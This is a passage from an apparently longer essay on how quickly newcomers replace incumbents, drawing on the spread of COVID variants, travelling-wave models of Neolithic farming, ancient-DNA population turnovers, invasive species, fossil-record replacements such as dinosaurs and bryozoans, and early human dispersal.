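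Omicron provides a closer check on the formula. On 7 December, a swab survey found about twelve Delta infections in England for every Omicron infection. By 23 December, there were nine Omicron infections for every Delta one. The ratio of Omicron to Delta had grown about 108-fold in 16 days, which gives a rise time of 9.5 days, compared with 9.3 days from the estimate by Grabowski and colleagues. But Omicron's advantage shrank over this period, with the ratio growing twelvefold in the first seven days and only ninefold in the next nine. The formula gives the right total time here because the faster early growth and slower later growth average out.

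One population can replace another even while their combined size shrinks. During England's second national lockdown, in November 2020, overall cases fell, but in 78 percent of local authorities Alpha was growing while the other variants declined. The third lockdown, from January 2021, cut Alpha too, from about 50,000 new cases a day to 2,750 at the start of April. Alpha still replaced the other variants, and the one most common in November fell to fewer than ten cases a day.

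The size of a growth advantage also doesn't reveal its cause. Grabowski and colleagues modelled Omicron in two ways. In one version, it passed between people four times as easily as Delta. In the other, it passed no more easily, but four times as many people could catch it because it evaded immunity from vaccination or earlier infection. The early weeks looked the same in both versions, with cases doubling every 2.5 days. Later, daily new infections peaked below 1 percent of the population in the first version and above 3 percent in the second. Forecasters could thus have used early data to predict when Omicron would take over, but not how large the epidemic would be.

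### The travelling wave

In a densely connected country, a virus variant meets its rivals almost everywhere at once. Farmers meet theirs only along a frontier, so the speed of the frontier sets the time they need to take over a continent. The statistician Ronald Fisher worked out the mathematics in 1937 for the spread of an advantageous gene, and the ecologist John Skellam applied it to animals and plants in 1951. Their model combines growth with random movement:

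∂N/∂t = rN(1 − N/K) + D∇²N.

Here N is the number of newcomers per square kilometre, and K is the highest density the land can support. The growth rate r is the newcomers' yearly rate of increase where land is still plentiful. The diffusion coefficient D measures how widely they scatter. On a flat surface, it equals the mean squared distance they move in a given period, divided by four times that period.

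The speed follows from what happens at the very edge. There N is tiny, so the term N/K drops out. Suppose the density ahead of the front falls off exponentially with distance, as e^(−k(x − vt)), where v is the speed of the front and k is the steepness of the fall. Putting this into the equation gives kv = r + Dk², or

v = r/k + Dk.

This is smallest when k = √(r/D), and a population that starts from a limited area settles down to that minimum speed:

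v = 2√(rD).

A fourfold increase in either growth or movement doubles the front's speed. The front advances at a constant rate, so the occupied territory grows with the square of time, far more slowly than the exponential growth of a virus variant in a well-mixed population.

The front is also narrow. *Inference for population dynamics in the Neolithic period* (2013) puts its width at √(D/r), or about 30 kilometres for early European farmers. As the front passes a place, the newcomers grow from 20 to 80 percent of the population the land can support in roughly 2.77/r years. If r is 3.2 percent a year, that is about 90 years, even if the front takes thousands of years to cross the continent.

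### The spread of farming across Europe

Farming began in the Near East and reached northern Europe about 5,500 to 6,000 years ago. In the 1970s, the archaeologist Albert Ammerman and the geneticist Luca Cavalli-Sforza proposed that it spread as a travelling wave of farmers, whose numbers grew at the frontier and whose children settled a little further on. They had measured its speed at about 1 kilometre a year, using dates from 53 sites.

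Whether the model predicts this speed depends on r and D, which have to come from other evidence. Fort and Méndez (1999), in *Time-Delayed Theory of the Neolithic Transition in Europe*, took r from two populations that had settled empty land and grown at about 3.2 percent a year. For movement, they used records of Ethiopian shifting cultivators and Australian Aborigines, whose mean squared displacement was 1,544 square kilometres per generation. This corresponds to a typical move of 39 kilometres. Dividing by four, and by a generation of 25 years, gives a D of about 15 square kilometres a year, so

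v = 2√(0.032 × 15) ≈ 1.4 kilometres a year.

Ammerman and Cavalli-Sforza had left out the division by four. With their values, growth of 3 percent a year and 1,700 square kilometres per generation, the omission doubles the predicted speed from 1.43 to 2.86 kilometres a year. The often-quoted figure of 1.4 already includes the correction for this omission and is still too fast.

Fort and Méndez traced the remaining gap to an assumption in Fisher's equation, which lets people move on as soon as they are born. In reality, children stay with their parents until they are grown. If a time τ passes between one move and the next, the speed becomes

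v = 2√(rD) / (1 + rτ/2).

With r at 0.032 and τ at 25 years, the denominator is 1.4, and the predicted speed falls to 1.0 kilometre a year.

*Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* (Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman, 2005) supports this with radiocarbon dates from a much larger set of 735 sites. It found that farming spread at 0.6 to 1.3 kilometres a year. The delayed model predicted 0.6 to 1.1, allowing for uncertainty in population growth, movement and generation length. Farming took more than 3,000 years, about a hundred generations, to reach north-western Europe.

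Speeds varied widely around this average from region to region. *Bayesian inference for a wavefront model of the Neolithisation of Europe* (2012) cites estimates of up to 5 kilometres a year along the Danube and Rhine and up to 10 along the Mediterranean coast, though other estimates for the coast are lower. In the simple model, a speed of 10 kilometres a year would require a D about fifty times the usual value. People who travel by boat can skip long stretches of coast, so the model's assumption of many short, random moves doesn't describe them. But farming didn't always spread quickly by sea. Farmers were on Cyprus by about 8200 BC, and Pinhasi and colleagues note that farming then took almost a thousand years to reach Crete.

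The match between predicted and observed speed also doesn't prove that farmers replaced hunter-gatherers, since hunter-gatherers could have learned to farm from their neighbours. In *Demic and cultural diffusion propagated the Neolithic transition*, Fort (2015) mapped local speeds from about 900 sites and compared them with models of migration, copying and mixtures of the two. He concluded that farming spread by migration in the Balkans and central Europe, among other regions, and by copying in northern Europe, the Alps and the area west of the Black Sea. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* finds a smaller role for copying across Europe as a whole. DNA from the people who lived through the change can settle the question that speeds alone can't.

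### Two replacements in Denmark

Denmark is a good test because Fort's map puts northern Europe among the regions where people copied their neighbours. *100 ancient genomes show repeated population turnovers in Neolithic Denmark* (Allentoft, Sikora et al., 2024) analyses the genomes of a hundred people who lived there over a span of 7,300 years. For the first 4,500 years, the hunter-gatherers stayed genetically much the same, even as their tools and way of life changed. Then, about 5,900 years ago, farmers with ancestry from Anatolia, in present-day Turkey, arrived and replaced them.

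The farmers carried 10 to 35 percent hunter-gatherer ancestry, but they had acquired most of it before they reached Denmark. Only some of them had ancestry from the local hunter-gatherers, and it made up less than about 10 percent. So in Denmark, at least, migrants brought farming. A few locals joined them. One man buried at Dragsholm had hunter-gatherer ancestry but a farmer's diet and grave goods. People like him persisted for decades and perhaps centuries.

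The farmers were dominant in Denmark for about a thousand years before a second group of migrants arrived, with ancestry from the steppe north of the Black and Caspian Seas. Allentoft and colleagues estimate that 876 to 1,100 years separated the first farmer ancestry from the first steppe ancestry. That interval doesn't measure how long either replacement took. The people who lived in Denmark after the second migration had 60 to 85 percent steppe ancestry and only 3 to 18 percent from the earlier Scandinavian farmers, with the rest from farmers further east.

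Both replacements look abrupt in the genomes, but there is too little evidence to time them precisely. The oldest skeleton in the sample with steppe ancestry is about 4,600 years old, as are the last two with farmer ancestry but no steppe ancestry. Settlers with a new burial custom had begun to occupy western Denmark about 200 years earlier, but none of their skeletons survive, so their ancestry is unknown.

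Denmark also shows that a wave can stop. Farmers had already replaced neighbouring hunter-gatherers, but farming entered Denmark more than a thousand years after it reached central Europe. The simple model doesn't explain this pause. Allentoft and colleagues suggest that rich fishing grounds supported a dense population of hunter-gatherers, who may also have been able to defend their territory.

### The arrival of the Beaker people in Britain

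Britain's farmers lost their dominance somewhat later. Around 2450 BC, people who made bell-shaped pots called Bell Beakers began to arrive from the continent. *The Beaker Phenomenon and the Genomic Transformation of Northwest Europe* (Olalde, Brace and colleagues, 2018) reports DNA from 155 people who lived in Britain between 4000 and 800 BC, of whom 51 predated the Beakers, 37 belonged to Beaker groups, and 67 lived later. It models each later person as a mixture of the earlier British farmers and continental Beaker people, using burials from Oostwoud in the Netherlands to represent the latter. It concludes that the newcomers replaced at least 90 percent of the gene pool, give or take 2 points, over a few hundred years.

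The Y chromosome, which passes from father to son, changed just as sharply. None of the 33 earlier men tested carried a Y chromosome from the group called R1b, while more than 90 percent of the 52 later men did.

Some locals may be missing from the sample if they cremated their dead, which leaves little DNA, while the newcomers buried theirs. The change would then look more sudden than it was. But the steppe ancestry persisted in all the later periods, so cremation can't explain the long-term result. Between 2450 and 2000 BC, the proportions of ancestry varied a good deal from person to person, as they would if two communities had only begun to mix. After that, people became more alike in ancestry, and the share from earlier farmers rose slightly.

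New samples have added detail without changing the overall account much. Olalde, Altena and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Lower Rhine-Meuse forager ancestry shaped Bell Beaker expansion*, connect the expansion to a population around the lower Rhine and Meuse. *Diachronic reuse of Neolithic burial monuments by Bronze Age newcomers* studies 30 people from south-western England and dates the change there to between 3100 and 2550 BC.

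If the newcomers went from 1 to 90 percent of the population in 450 years with no further immigration, they would have needed to grow about 1.5 percent a year faster than the locals, or have one and a half times as many surviving children per generation. That is a big difference, but it is only half the growth rate that Fort and Méndez report for settlers on empty land. Continued immigration would reduce the advantage they needed. The population could therefore have changed this quickly without a massacre, although the speed doesn't rule one out.

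### Violence, disease or migration

Researchers disagree about why the earlier farmers almost disappeared. Allentoft and colleagues cite archaeological evidence of violence in Denmark and elsewhere during the steppe migrations. They also cite plague, and note that forests grew back after 5,000 years ago, which suggests that farmers had abandoned their fields before the newcomers came.

The case for disease has become stronger. Populations across much of Europe declined between about 5,300 and 4,900 years ago. *Repeated plague infections across six generations of Neolithic Farmers* examined 108 people from Scandinavian tombs of the period and found plague bacteria in at least 17 percent of them, from three waves of infection over about 120 years. Some researchers had doubted that such early strains could cause serious epidemics. *Lethal plague outbreaks in Lake Baikal hunter-gatherers 5,500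 years ago* found plague bacteria in 18 of 46 people from small foraging groups in Siberia, which makes it less plausible that the infection was harmless. Still, bacteria in a skeleton show at most how one person died, and no one has shown that plague caused a whole population to decline.

A tomb at Bury, near Paris, helps separate the decline from the migrations. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* reports 132 genomes from two periods of burial, separated by a gap that began around 3000 BC. The people buried after the gap were largely unrelated to those buried before it, but they were farmers from further south, so a steppe invasion isn't needed to explain the break. The region's population seems to have collapsed first, and people from nearby then moved in.

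If the same happened in Denmark, the steppe migrants partly filled a vacancy that they had not created. Their rapid rise would then be weak evidence of how fast they could have displaced a healthy population. This explanation fits Britain less well, because the Beaker groups arrived about 500 years after the general decline had ended. The survivors could have recovered by then, unless disease or poor harvests kept their numbers down. Olalde and colleagues list changes in technology, social organisation, climate and disease as possible causes, but do not choose among them.

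The DNA shows that people moved, but moving into occupied land does not alone explain why the newcomers ended up with 90 percent of the descendants, so migration is not really an alternative to these explanations.

### Cane toads and brown tree snakes

Introduced animals make the early stages easier to see, because people often know when they arrived. In 1935, sugar researchers brought about a hundred cane toads to Queensland, hoping they would eat beetles that damaged sugarcane. The edge of the toads' range advanced about 10 kilometres a year from the 1940s to the 1960s and more than 50 kilometres a year by the early 2000s.

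A wave with fixed r and D can't accelerate like this, because a fivefold rise in speed requires a 25-fold rise in the product of r and D. *Invasion and the evolution of speed in toads* (Phillips, Brown and colleagues, 2006) found that toads with longer legs moved faster and reached new areas first, and that toads at the front had longer legs than those in long-settled areas. The fastest toads arrive at the front together and breed with each other, so their offspring are faster still. Because the spread selects for speed, a forecast based on the first thirty years would have been far below the speed the toads later reached.

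The brown tree snake reached Guam, an island in the western Pacific, shortly after the Second World War, probably as a stowaway in military cargo. The island's forest birds, which had evolved without such a predator, began to disappear in the 1960s, first in the south and later in the north. Biologists suspected disease and pesticides until the ecologist Julie Savidge established in the 1980s that the snakes were responsible. By then, most of the native forest bird species were gone or nearly gone.

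Ordinary population growth is enough to explain the delay. Growing from ten snakes to a million takes about 17 doublings. If these were spread evenly over 35 years, the island would have held less than a tenth of the final number for the first 27. The delay was long enough for the damage to become irreversible before anyone had identified its cause.

### The newcomers that fail

People study these examples because the newcomers succeeded, but most newcomers fail. In 1996, the ecologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter proposed a "tens rule," under which about 10 percent of species introduced into the wild establish themselves and about 10 percent of those become pests. By this rule, about 99 percent of introduced species never become pests.

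The rule underestimates how often some groups succeed. In *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America* (2005), Jonathan Jeschke and David Strayer studied fish, mammals and birds that people had moved between the two continents. About half of the species established themselves, and about half of those spread, so roughly three-quarters of the introduced species never became invasive. The true failure rate is probably higher, because failed introductions often go unrecorded.

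An advantage does not guarantee success either, because a few unlucky deaths can wipe out a newcomer while it is rare. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane calculated in 1927 that a single mutant with a small advantage s per generation survives with a probability of about 2s. A mutant that leaves 5 percent more offspring than its rivals thus dies out about nine times in ten. Larger founding groups and repeated arrivals improve the odds. Delta was hard to stop partly because it entered England many times.

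Virus surveillance recorded variants that failed to spread widely as well as those that succeeded. Vöhringer and colleagues identified 328 lineages of SARS-CoV-2 in England in ten months, but only Alpha and Delta each came to make up nearly all infections. Beta entered the country at least 45 times and never became established. Kappa arrived at about the same time as Delta and was introduced a similar number of times, but grew much more slowly. The rise of Alpha and Delta is therefore a poor guide to how fast a typical new variant spreads.

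## How animal groups rose to dominance in the fossil record

Virus variants and early farmers took between weeks and thousands of years to replace their rivals. Fossils record replacements on a much larger scale, where whole groups of animals, such as dinosaurs or clams, took over from other groups across the planet. Palaeontologists explain these replacements in two main ways. In competitive displacement, the newcomer outperforms the incumbent while both are present. In a vacancy, something else, such as a mass extinction, removes the incumbent, and the newcomer expands into the space it left.

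When a newcomer displaces an incumbent, the speed of its rise depends on its growth advantage, and the incumbent should decline as the newcomer rises. A newcomer that fills a vacancy may instead stay minor for a very long time and then rise abruptly, as fast as it can multiply and evolve.

Palaeontologists usually count species or genera (groups of closely related species) because they can rarely estimate how many individuals there were. A group's growth rate is then the rate at which new genera appear minus the rate at which existing ones die out. New genera take a long time to evolve, so even a quick takeover can look slow by this measure.

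### The rise of the dinosaurs

The oldest undisputed dinosaurs lived about 230 million years ago, in the Late Triassic. They were small, walked on two legs and shared the land with many larger animals. These included crocodile relatives known as crocodile-line archosaurs, some of which were big predators and others armoured plant-eaters called aetosaurs. They also included therapsids, the group containing the ancestors of mammals and the beaked, plant-eating dicynodonts. About 30 million years later, in the Early Jurassic, dinosaurs were the main large plant-eaters and predators on land.

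Dinosaurs may have become dominant because they moved, breathed, fed or regulated their temperature more efficiently than their rivals (the competition model), or because changes in climate and mass extinctions removed those rivals first (the opportunism model).

*Digestive contents and food webs record the advent of dinosaur supremacy* (Qvarnström, Vikberg Wernström and colleagues, 2024) examines who ate what during the changeover, using 532 bromalites (fossil droppings, vomit and gut contents) from eight sites in the Polish Basin. The team scanned more than a hundred of them with intense X-rays, which revealed beetles, fish scales and bone fragments, and dissolved others in acid to recover pieces of leaves. They matched each type of bromalite to a likely producer by its size, shape and contents, and by the bones and footprints found in the same rocks. They then reconstructed food webs for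 five successive communities. The dates in the table are approximate.

| Million years ago | Dinosaurs and their close relatives | Other land animals |
|---|---|---|
| 230 | *Silesaurus*, a small omnivorous relative of dinosaurs | A large crocodile-line predator, aetosaurs, dicynodonts |
| 215 | The first predatory dinosaurs, alongside relatives of *Silesaurus* | A large crocodile-line predator, aetosaurs, turtles, probably dicynodonts |
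| 210–205 | More predators, including the first large ones, and a small early plant-eater or omnivore | *Lisowicia*, the largest known dicynodont |
| 203 | Medium-sized to large plant-eaters of the long-necked line, small plant-eaters, varied predators | Small crocodile relatives, large amphibians |
| 201 | Large and small plant-eaters, and predators with footprints up to 55 centimetres long | Small crocodile relatives, early relatives of mammals, a large turtle |

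The droppings suggest why dinosaurs replaced earlier plant-eaters. Those attributed to the dicynodont *Lisowicia* contain mostly conifers. The climate then became wetter and other plants spread. Plant-eating dinosaurs of the earliest Jurassic ate seed ferns, cycads and relatives of the ginkgo, and swallowed charred wood, perhaps by accident after wildfires. Qvarnström and colleagues argue that dicynodonts and aetosaurs were too specialized to switch easily to the new plants. Some predatory dinosaurs were already large by then, and predators evolved to enormous sizes after the large plant-eating dinosaurs appeared.

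They conclude that chance events and a competitive advantage both contributed to the dinosaurs' rise. In Poland, the older groups lost the most diversity between about 210 and 205 million years ago, several million years before the mass extinction that ended the Triassic, so that extinction can't have caused all of their decline there. The large plant-eating dinosaurs already lived in most of the rest of central Europe and seem to have migrated to Poland when conditions allowed, rather than evolving there. Their sudden appearance in the Polish rocks therefore shows when they arrived, but little about how long they took to evolve.

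The five communities are also snapshots, on average more than seven million years apart, so either a gradual replacement or a series of quick ones could have produced them. The suggestion that the Polish sequence holds worldwide still needs testing outside Poland.

### Different jaws, different food

If dinosaurs displaced other plant-eaters through competition, the two groups should have eaten similar food in similar ways. Singh, Elsler and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Niche partitioning shaped herbivore macroevolution through the early Mesozoic* by measuring 136 jaws of plant-eating animals from the Triassic and Early Jurassic. They used each jaw's shape and leverage to sort the animals into five feeding guilds: unspecialised feeders, animals that took large and strong bites, crushers of hard food, animals that cut and mashed plants, and heavy chewers.

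The main groups of plant-eaters mostly belonged to different feeding guilds, as did most of the animals found together at the same site. Therapsids also had more efficient jaws than the early long-necked dinosaurs, which had quick but weak bites and relied more on the gut to break down food, so dinosaurs evidently did not rise to dominance by having better jaws.

Low overlap is weaker evidence against competition than it seems, because animals that compete for food may evolve to eat different things. The separate guilds could therefore be the result of earlier competition. Singh and colleagues describe the animals as evolving to avoid competitive pressure. Jaws also provide no evidence of whether the animals competed for water or nesting sites.

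The timing supports opportunism. The guilds changed most around three crises: the end-Permian extinction 252 million years ago, a swing from dry to wet climate and back about 233 million years ago, and the end-Triassic extinction 201 million years ago. Before the second crisis, dicynodonts and rhynchosaurs, another group of beaked plant-eaters, made up 50 to 80 percent of the individuals in well-sampled communities. Afterwards they became rare, and aetosaurs and plant-eating dinosaurs took their place, reaching 80 to 90 percent in some communities. The survivors of the older groups had increasingly specialised jaws, which would have left them more exposed to the next change in vegetation. However, none of the measured changes in jaws from one stage of the Triassic to the next remains statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons.

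Singh and colleagues conclude that dinosaurs needed disasters to create opportunities and had an advantage afterward. This is close to the conclusion from Poland, although the two teams date the worst losses of the older groups more than 20 million years apart.

### When the dinosaurs' rise began

The 30-million-year figure is the time from the first dinosaurs or their close relatives to dinosaur dominance. Much of that time passed before dinosaurs overtook their rivals. Chiarenza (2024), in *The macroecology of Mesozoic dinosaurs*, reports that in the Late Triassic dinosaurs had fewer species and a narrower range of body forms than crocodile-line archosaurs. In the Early Jurassic, dinosaurs had the wider range of body forms. He thinks it unlikely that dinosaurs gradually outcompeted their rivals, and writes that researchers currently favour the view that dinosaurs took advantage of opportunities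 after the end-Triassic extinction. One proposal is that volcanic eruptions caused short cold spells, which dinosaurs tolerated better than their rivals did.

How long the rise took depends on which event started it. If it began when the older groups declined in Poland, dinosaurs took roughly 4 to 9 million years to reach the dominance seen there 201 million years ago. If it began with the end-Triassic extinction, its length can't be estimated from the Polish rocks, because the last community dates from just before to just after that extinction. The worldwide comparison doesn't narrow the estimate much, because it treats the Early Jurassic, which lasted some 27 million years, as a single period.

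These accounts may all be partly right, because dinosaurs probably took over at different times in different regions. The takeover would then appear longer in a worldwide average than it was in most regions, as with modern humans replacing Neanderthals in Europe.

### Mammals after the asteroid

The rise of mammals is the clearest case of a group filling a place left empty by extinction. The third Polish community already included a small early relative of mammals more than 200 million years ago. Yet mammals were still small when an asteroid struck 66 million years ago and wiped out all dinosaurs except birds. *Placental crises* estimates that the last common ancestor of placental mammals, the group that includes humans and most other living mammals, lived 80 to 100 million years ago, long before the impact. It also notes that the maximum size of mammals rose steeply only after the extinction.

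The best record of the first million years comes from Corral Bluffs in Colorado. Science in the Classroom's *Did the dinosaur extinction lead to the evolution of larger mammals?* reproduces, with notes, the 2019 paper in which Tyler Lyson and colleagues described it. They collected fossils from more than 150 levels in about 250 metres of rock and dated them using volcanic ash and reversals of the Earth's magnetic field. They estimated body mass from skulls and molar teeth. The table uses their figures, except the one for the largest of the first survivors, which comes from Science News' *Remarkable fossils capture mammals’ recovery after the dino-killing asteroid*.

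| Time | Largest known mammal |
|---|---|
| Just before the extinction | 8 kg |
| Just after | 0.5 kg |
| Within 100,000 years | 6 kg |
| About 300,000 years after | more than 20 kg |
| About 700,000 years after | 47 kg |

Mammals roughly regained their old maximum size within 100,000 years after the dinosaurs disappeared, and by 700,000 years the largest were several times bigger. Mammals had never come close to the larger size in well over 100 million years alongside dinosaurs, so the dinosaurs' disappearance very likely contributed to the increase.

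The maximum size of mammals first doubled about every 28,000 years, and later only about every 200,000. Evolution can go much faster than either rate. If a generation lasted two years, the faster rate required an increase of only 0.005 percent per generation, far less than animals change in selection experiments. Food probably set the pace of the recovery. Ferns and palms dominated at first, and a diverse forest took about 300,000 years to return. The larger plant-eaters appeared at about that time, together with new members of the walnut family, whose nuts may have fed them. The 34- and 47-kilogram mammals appeared at about the same time as the first known members of the bean family. Lyson and colleagues also found that the increases in size coincided with warm periods. They could not tell whether the larger mammals evolved in the area or moved in from elsewhere.

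The series has other weaknesses. Its earliest mammals come from nearby sites, but the 8-kilogram animal comes from North Dakota. *Persistent body size bias in the fossil record* (Lindholm and Close, 2025) found a severe bias towards large species in the North American mammal record. This bias affects the maximum size less than the average, but a maximum based on a few skulls still depends partly on chance.

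It is also unclear how well Colorado represents the world. *Brawn before bite in endemic Asian eutherian mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction* reports that about 80 percent of the rock sections that record the mammals' recovery are in North America, and only 3 percent of sites are in Asia. But mammals in China had large teeth early in this period, which suggests that they grew larger early there too. In Science News Explores' *Fossils show mammals’ rise to dominance after the dino-killing asteroid*, the palaeontologist Steve Brusatte says that less complete fossils from New Mexico point to the same rapid recovery.

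### Clams and brachiopods

Clams and brachiopods were long the textbook case of competitive displacement. Like clams, brachiopods have two shells and filter food from seawater, but the two groups are not closely related. Brachiopods were among the most common animals on the seabed before the end-Permian extinction, and clams are far more common today. Since the nineteenth century, naturalists had described brachiopods gradually declining as clams increased, and concluded that clams were better designed.

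Gould and Calloway (1980), in *Clams and brachiopods*, showed that the apparent replacement of brachiopods by clams came from one event, the end-Permian extinction, rather than a gradual decline. The extinction devastated brachiopods and did relatively little harm to clams. Gould and Calloway counted genera through time and examined the periods before and after the extinction separately. Within each period, the numbers of clams and brachiopods tended to rise and fall together, whereas competition should make one fall as the other rises. The remaining ups and downs still matched after they removed the long-term trends.

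Part of the match may be an artefact, as Gould and Calloway acknowledged, because periods that left more rock yield more fossils of both groups. This bias could hide a weak effect of competition, but it couldn't create the sudden drop at the end of the Permian.

Later researchers disagreed about whether the two groups had affected each other at all. One team concluded in 2015 that extinctions among clams had helped new brachiopods to evolve. Guo, Flannery-Sutherland and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian analyses indicate bivalves did not drive the downfall of brachiopods*, examined more than 330,000 fossil finds ("bivalves" is the scientific name for clams and their relatives). They found that fewer new brachiopods evolved when clams were diverse, which also seemed to suggest competition, but fewer new clams evolved at those times too. The correlation arose because both groups produced many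 new genera after mass extinctions, when diversity was low. It disappeared in periods without a mass extinction.

In the end-Permian extinction, brachiopods died out at almost twice the rate of clams. The seas then became extremely hot. Clams diversified at once, while brachiopods took about two million years longer to recover, perhaps because they tolerate heat less well. Clams did not prevent the surviving orders of brachiopods from later regaining their Permian diversity.

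Clams can still harm brachiopods locally. In experiments with cages on the seabed, mussels increased brachiopod deaths, especially where predators were absent. Guo and colleagues accept such effects but find no sign that they added up over millions of years.

How long clams took to replace brachiopods also depends on what is counted. The extinction took about 60,000 years. Individual clams far outnumbered individual brachiopods almost immediately afterwards, but the replacement became evident in the number of genera only about 100 million years later. *Taxonomic and ecologic transitions in Triassic marine bivalve communities* reports that the speed of the clams' recovery is also disputed, partly because some researchers study single regions and others the whole world.

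### A model of displacement in bryozoans

Bryozoans provide better evidence of competition. They are colonies of tiny animals that encrust rocks and shells, and when two colonies meet, one often grows over the other. Fossils preserve these contests, and in most of them a group called the cheilostomes overgrew an older group, the cyclostomes. McKinney found that cheilostomes have larger mouths and produce stronger feeding currents, which may explain why they seem to grow faster.

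Sepkoski, McKinney and Lidgard (2000), in *Competitive displacement among post-Paleozoic cyclostome and cheilostome bryozoans*, asked whether such contests could explain the history of the two groups worldwide. They used a coupled logistic model, which in its simplest form has two equations:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁[1 − (N₁ + N₂)/K₁]

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂[1 − (N₁ + N₂)/K₂]

Here N₁ is the number of cyclostome genera and N₂ the number of cheilostome genera. Each r is a group's net growth rate when the sea is nearly empty, and each K is the combined number of genera at which that group stops growing. Suppose K₂ is larger than K₁ because cheilostomes cope better with crowding. Both groups grow at first, but when the total passes K₁, cyclostomes start to decline while cheilostomes keep growing until the total reaches K₂.

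If both groups have the same r, the growth advantage of the cheilostomes is

s = r(N₁ + N₂)(1/K₁ − 1/K₂).

The advantage is close to zero in an empty sea and increases as the sea fills. A mass extinction therefore slows displacement, because it gives both groups room to grow. Displacement can be very slow even in a full sea: if r is 4 percent per million years and K₂ is 1.5 times K₁, the advantage never exceeds 2 percent per million years, which corresponds to a rise time of about 140 million years.

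The incumbent's extinction rate also limits how fast it can be replaced. If competition only prevents new cyclostome genera from forming, the group can't shrink faster than its existing genera die out. At 2 percent per million years, close to the rates Guo and colleagues estimate for Jurassic clams, the group would take 35 million years to lose half of them. Sepkoski and colleagues likewise attributed the cyclostomes' slow loss of diversity to their low extinction rate. Their model matched the history of both groups, but only after they added a mass extinction similar in date and size to the one that killed the dinosaurs.

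A good fit doesn't prove that competition caused the pattern. Scott Lidgard, who built the model with two colleagues, later tested it with more than twice as much data as earlier studies had. *When fossil clades 'compete'* (Lidgard, Di Martino and colleagues, 2021) analysed 40,190 fossil occurrences. Cheilostomes overtook cyclostomes in number of species within local communities about 85 to 75 million years ago, and in number of genera worldwide about 77 to 69 million years ago. Both crossovers probably happened before the asteroid struck, so cheilostomes did not need the space it opened up in order to overtake cyclostomes.

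The team then tested whether past changes in one group helped to predict later changes in the other. They found no sign that the appearance of new cheilostomes was followed by fewer new cyclostomes or more cyclostome extinctions, as would be expected if cheilostomes had displaced cyclostomes. The best-supported relationship was between the two groups' extinction rates, which seemed to influence each other. The team also could not connect the changing make-up of local communities with worldwide rates.

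Cyclostomes also kept roughly the same worldwide diversity over the last 66 million years while cheilostomes continued to diversify, so the cyclostomes' share fell mainly because cheilostomes grew. Competition may still have played a role, since cyclostomes might have diversified more without cheilostomes. Lidgard and colleagues had too few records of overgrowth to test that directly, and their series were short. Sepkoski had also applied the coupled logistic model to clams and brachiopods, but the evidence for it there is weaker. The model requires brachiopods to decline well before the end-Permian extinction, but Guo and colleagues found that they were still highly diverse.

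### Groups that waited millions of years

Cheilostomes first appeared more than 150 million years ago, so they took about 80 million years to become the larger group. In 1990, the palaeontologists David Jablonski and David Bottjer called such delays between a group's origin and its diversification "macroevolutionary lags". In his 2023 book *Sleeping Beauties*, the biologist Andreas Wagner uses the title phrase for innovations with a long lag, and grasses are one of his main examples. Fossil dinosaur droppings from India contain traces of grass, so grasses existed by about 66 million years ago. Grasslands became widespread only in roughly the last 25 million years, as climates grew drier.

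Lags can have several causes. An incumbent group held mammals back until it disappeared, and an unsuitable climate held back grasses. Other groups may have lacked a second innovation. Cheilostomes, for instance, diversified rapidly only after some began to brood their larvae.

A small start is enough to explain some lags. At a net rate of 5 percent per million years, a group takes about 92 million years to grow from one species to a hundred. Many other groups stayed rare until they died out, so a long history of rarity doesn't mean that a rise is coming.

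### Rises too fast for fossils to show

None of these durations sets a minimum for how long a rise takes. Fossil dates have errors of thousands of years or more, so a replacement that took a few centuries would look instantaneous. At Corral Bluffs, an unusually detailed record, a metre of rock represents about 4,400 years on average, and the fossil levels are about 7,000 years apart. If one mammal had spread across North America and displaced its rivals in 500 years, the event would occupy about 11 centimetres of rock, most likely between two fossil levels, and the new animal would be absent from one level and present in the next.

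A group that rose and collapsed within a few thousand years might leave no trace. The fossil record therefore overrepresents dominance that lasted, and we can't tell from it how often short-lived takeovers occurred. At the rate sediment built up at Corral Bluffs, less than five centimetres would accumulate in the two centuries it took the human population to grow from one billion to eight billion.

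## When humans came to dominate other species

The rise of humans is recent enough to trace in more detail than that of the dinosaurs, from tools, footprints, the DNA of other animals and, for the last few centuries, censuses and whaling records. There is still no single answer to how long it took. About 300,000 years passed between the first *Homo sapiens* and the point when people and their livestock together weighed as much as all wild mammals. In New Zealand, people wiped out the largest land animals less than two centuries after landing.

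### From the first humans to industry

| Step | Estimated date |
|---|---|
| First *Homo sapiens* | about 300,000 years ago (350,000 to 230,000) |
| Lasting spread out of Africa | 60,000 to 50,000 years ago |
| Arrival in Australia | 65,000 to 50,000 years ago |
| Arrival in the Americas | 23,000 to 16,000 years ago |
| First farming | about 11,500 years ago |
| First industrial economy | about AD 1760 to 1800 |

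The earliest date depends on what counts as *Homo sapiens*. *New fossils from Jebel Irhoud, Morocco and the pan-African origin of Homo sapiens* (Hublin, Ben-Ncer and colleagues, 2017) describes skulls found with burnt flints that gave a luminescence age of 315,000 ± 34,000 years. The faces look modern, but the braincases are long and low, so some researchers see these people as ancestors of the species rather than early members. If the species includes only skulls with a high, rounded braincase, the oldest comes from Omo Kibish in Ethiopia and is at least about 230,000 years old.

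*Homo sapiens* had reached western Asia by about 180,000 years ago, but those early migrants left few or no descendants among people living today. The date of the later, lasting spread limits how early the main ancestors of today's Aboriginal Australians could have arrived. In *Human occupation of northern Australia by 65,000 years ago*, Clarkson, Jacobs and colleagues (2017) base that date on luminescence dating of the sand around buried tools at the Madjedbebe rock shelter. But Aboriginal Australians, like other people outside Africa, carry DNA from interbreeding with Neanderthals, which Sümer and colleagues date to 49,000 to 45,000 years ago. If both dates are right, the toolmakers at Madjedbebe were not the main ancestors of today's Aboriginal Australians. Some archaeologists suspect instead that the tools sank into older sand.

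For much of the twentieth century, archaeologists believed that the first Americans were the people who made Clovis spear points about 13,000 years ago. *Evidence of humans in North America during the Last Glacial Maximum* (Bennett, Bustos and colleagues, 2021) reported human footprints at White Sands, New Mexico, from 23,000 to 21,000 years ago. Those dates came from the seeds of a water plant, which can take up old carbon from groundwater and appear older than they are, but later dates from pollen and quartz agreed with them. Few widely accepted American sites date from between the footprints and about 16,000 years ago, so the earliest arrivals may have been very few or may have died out.

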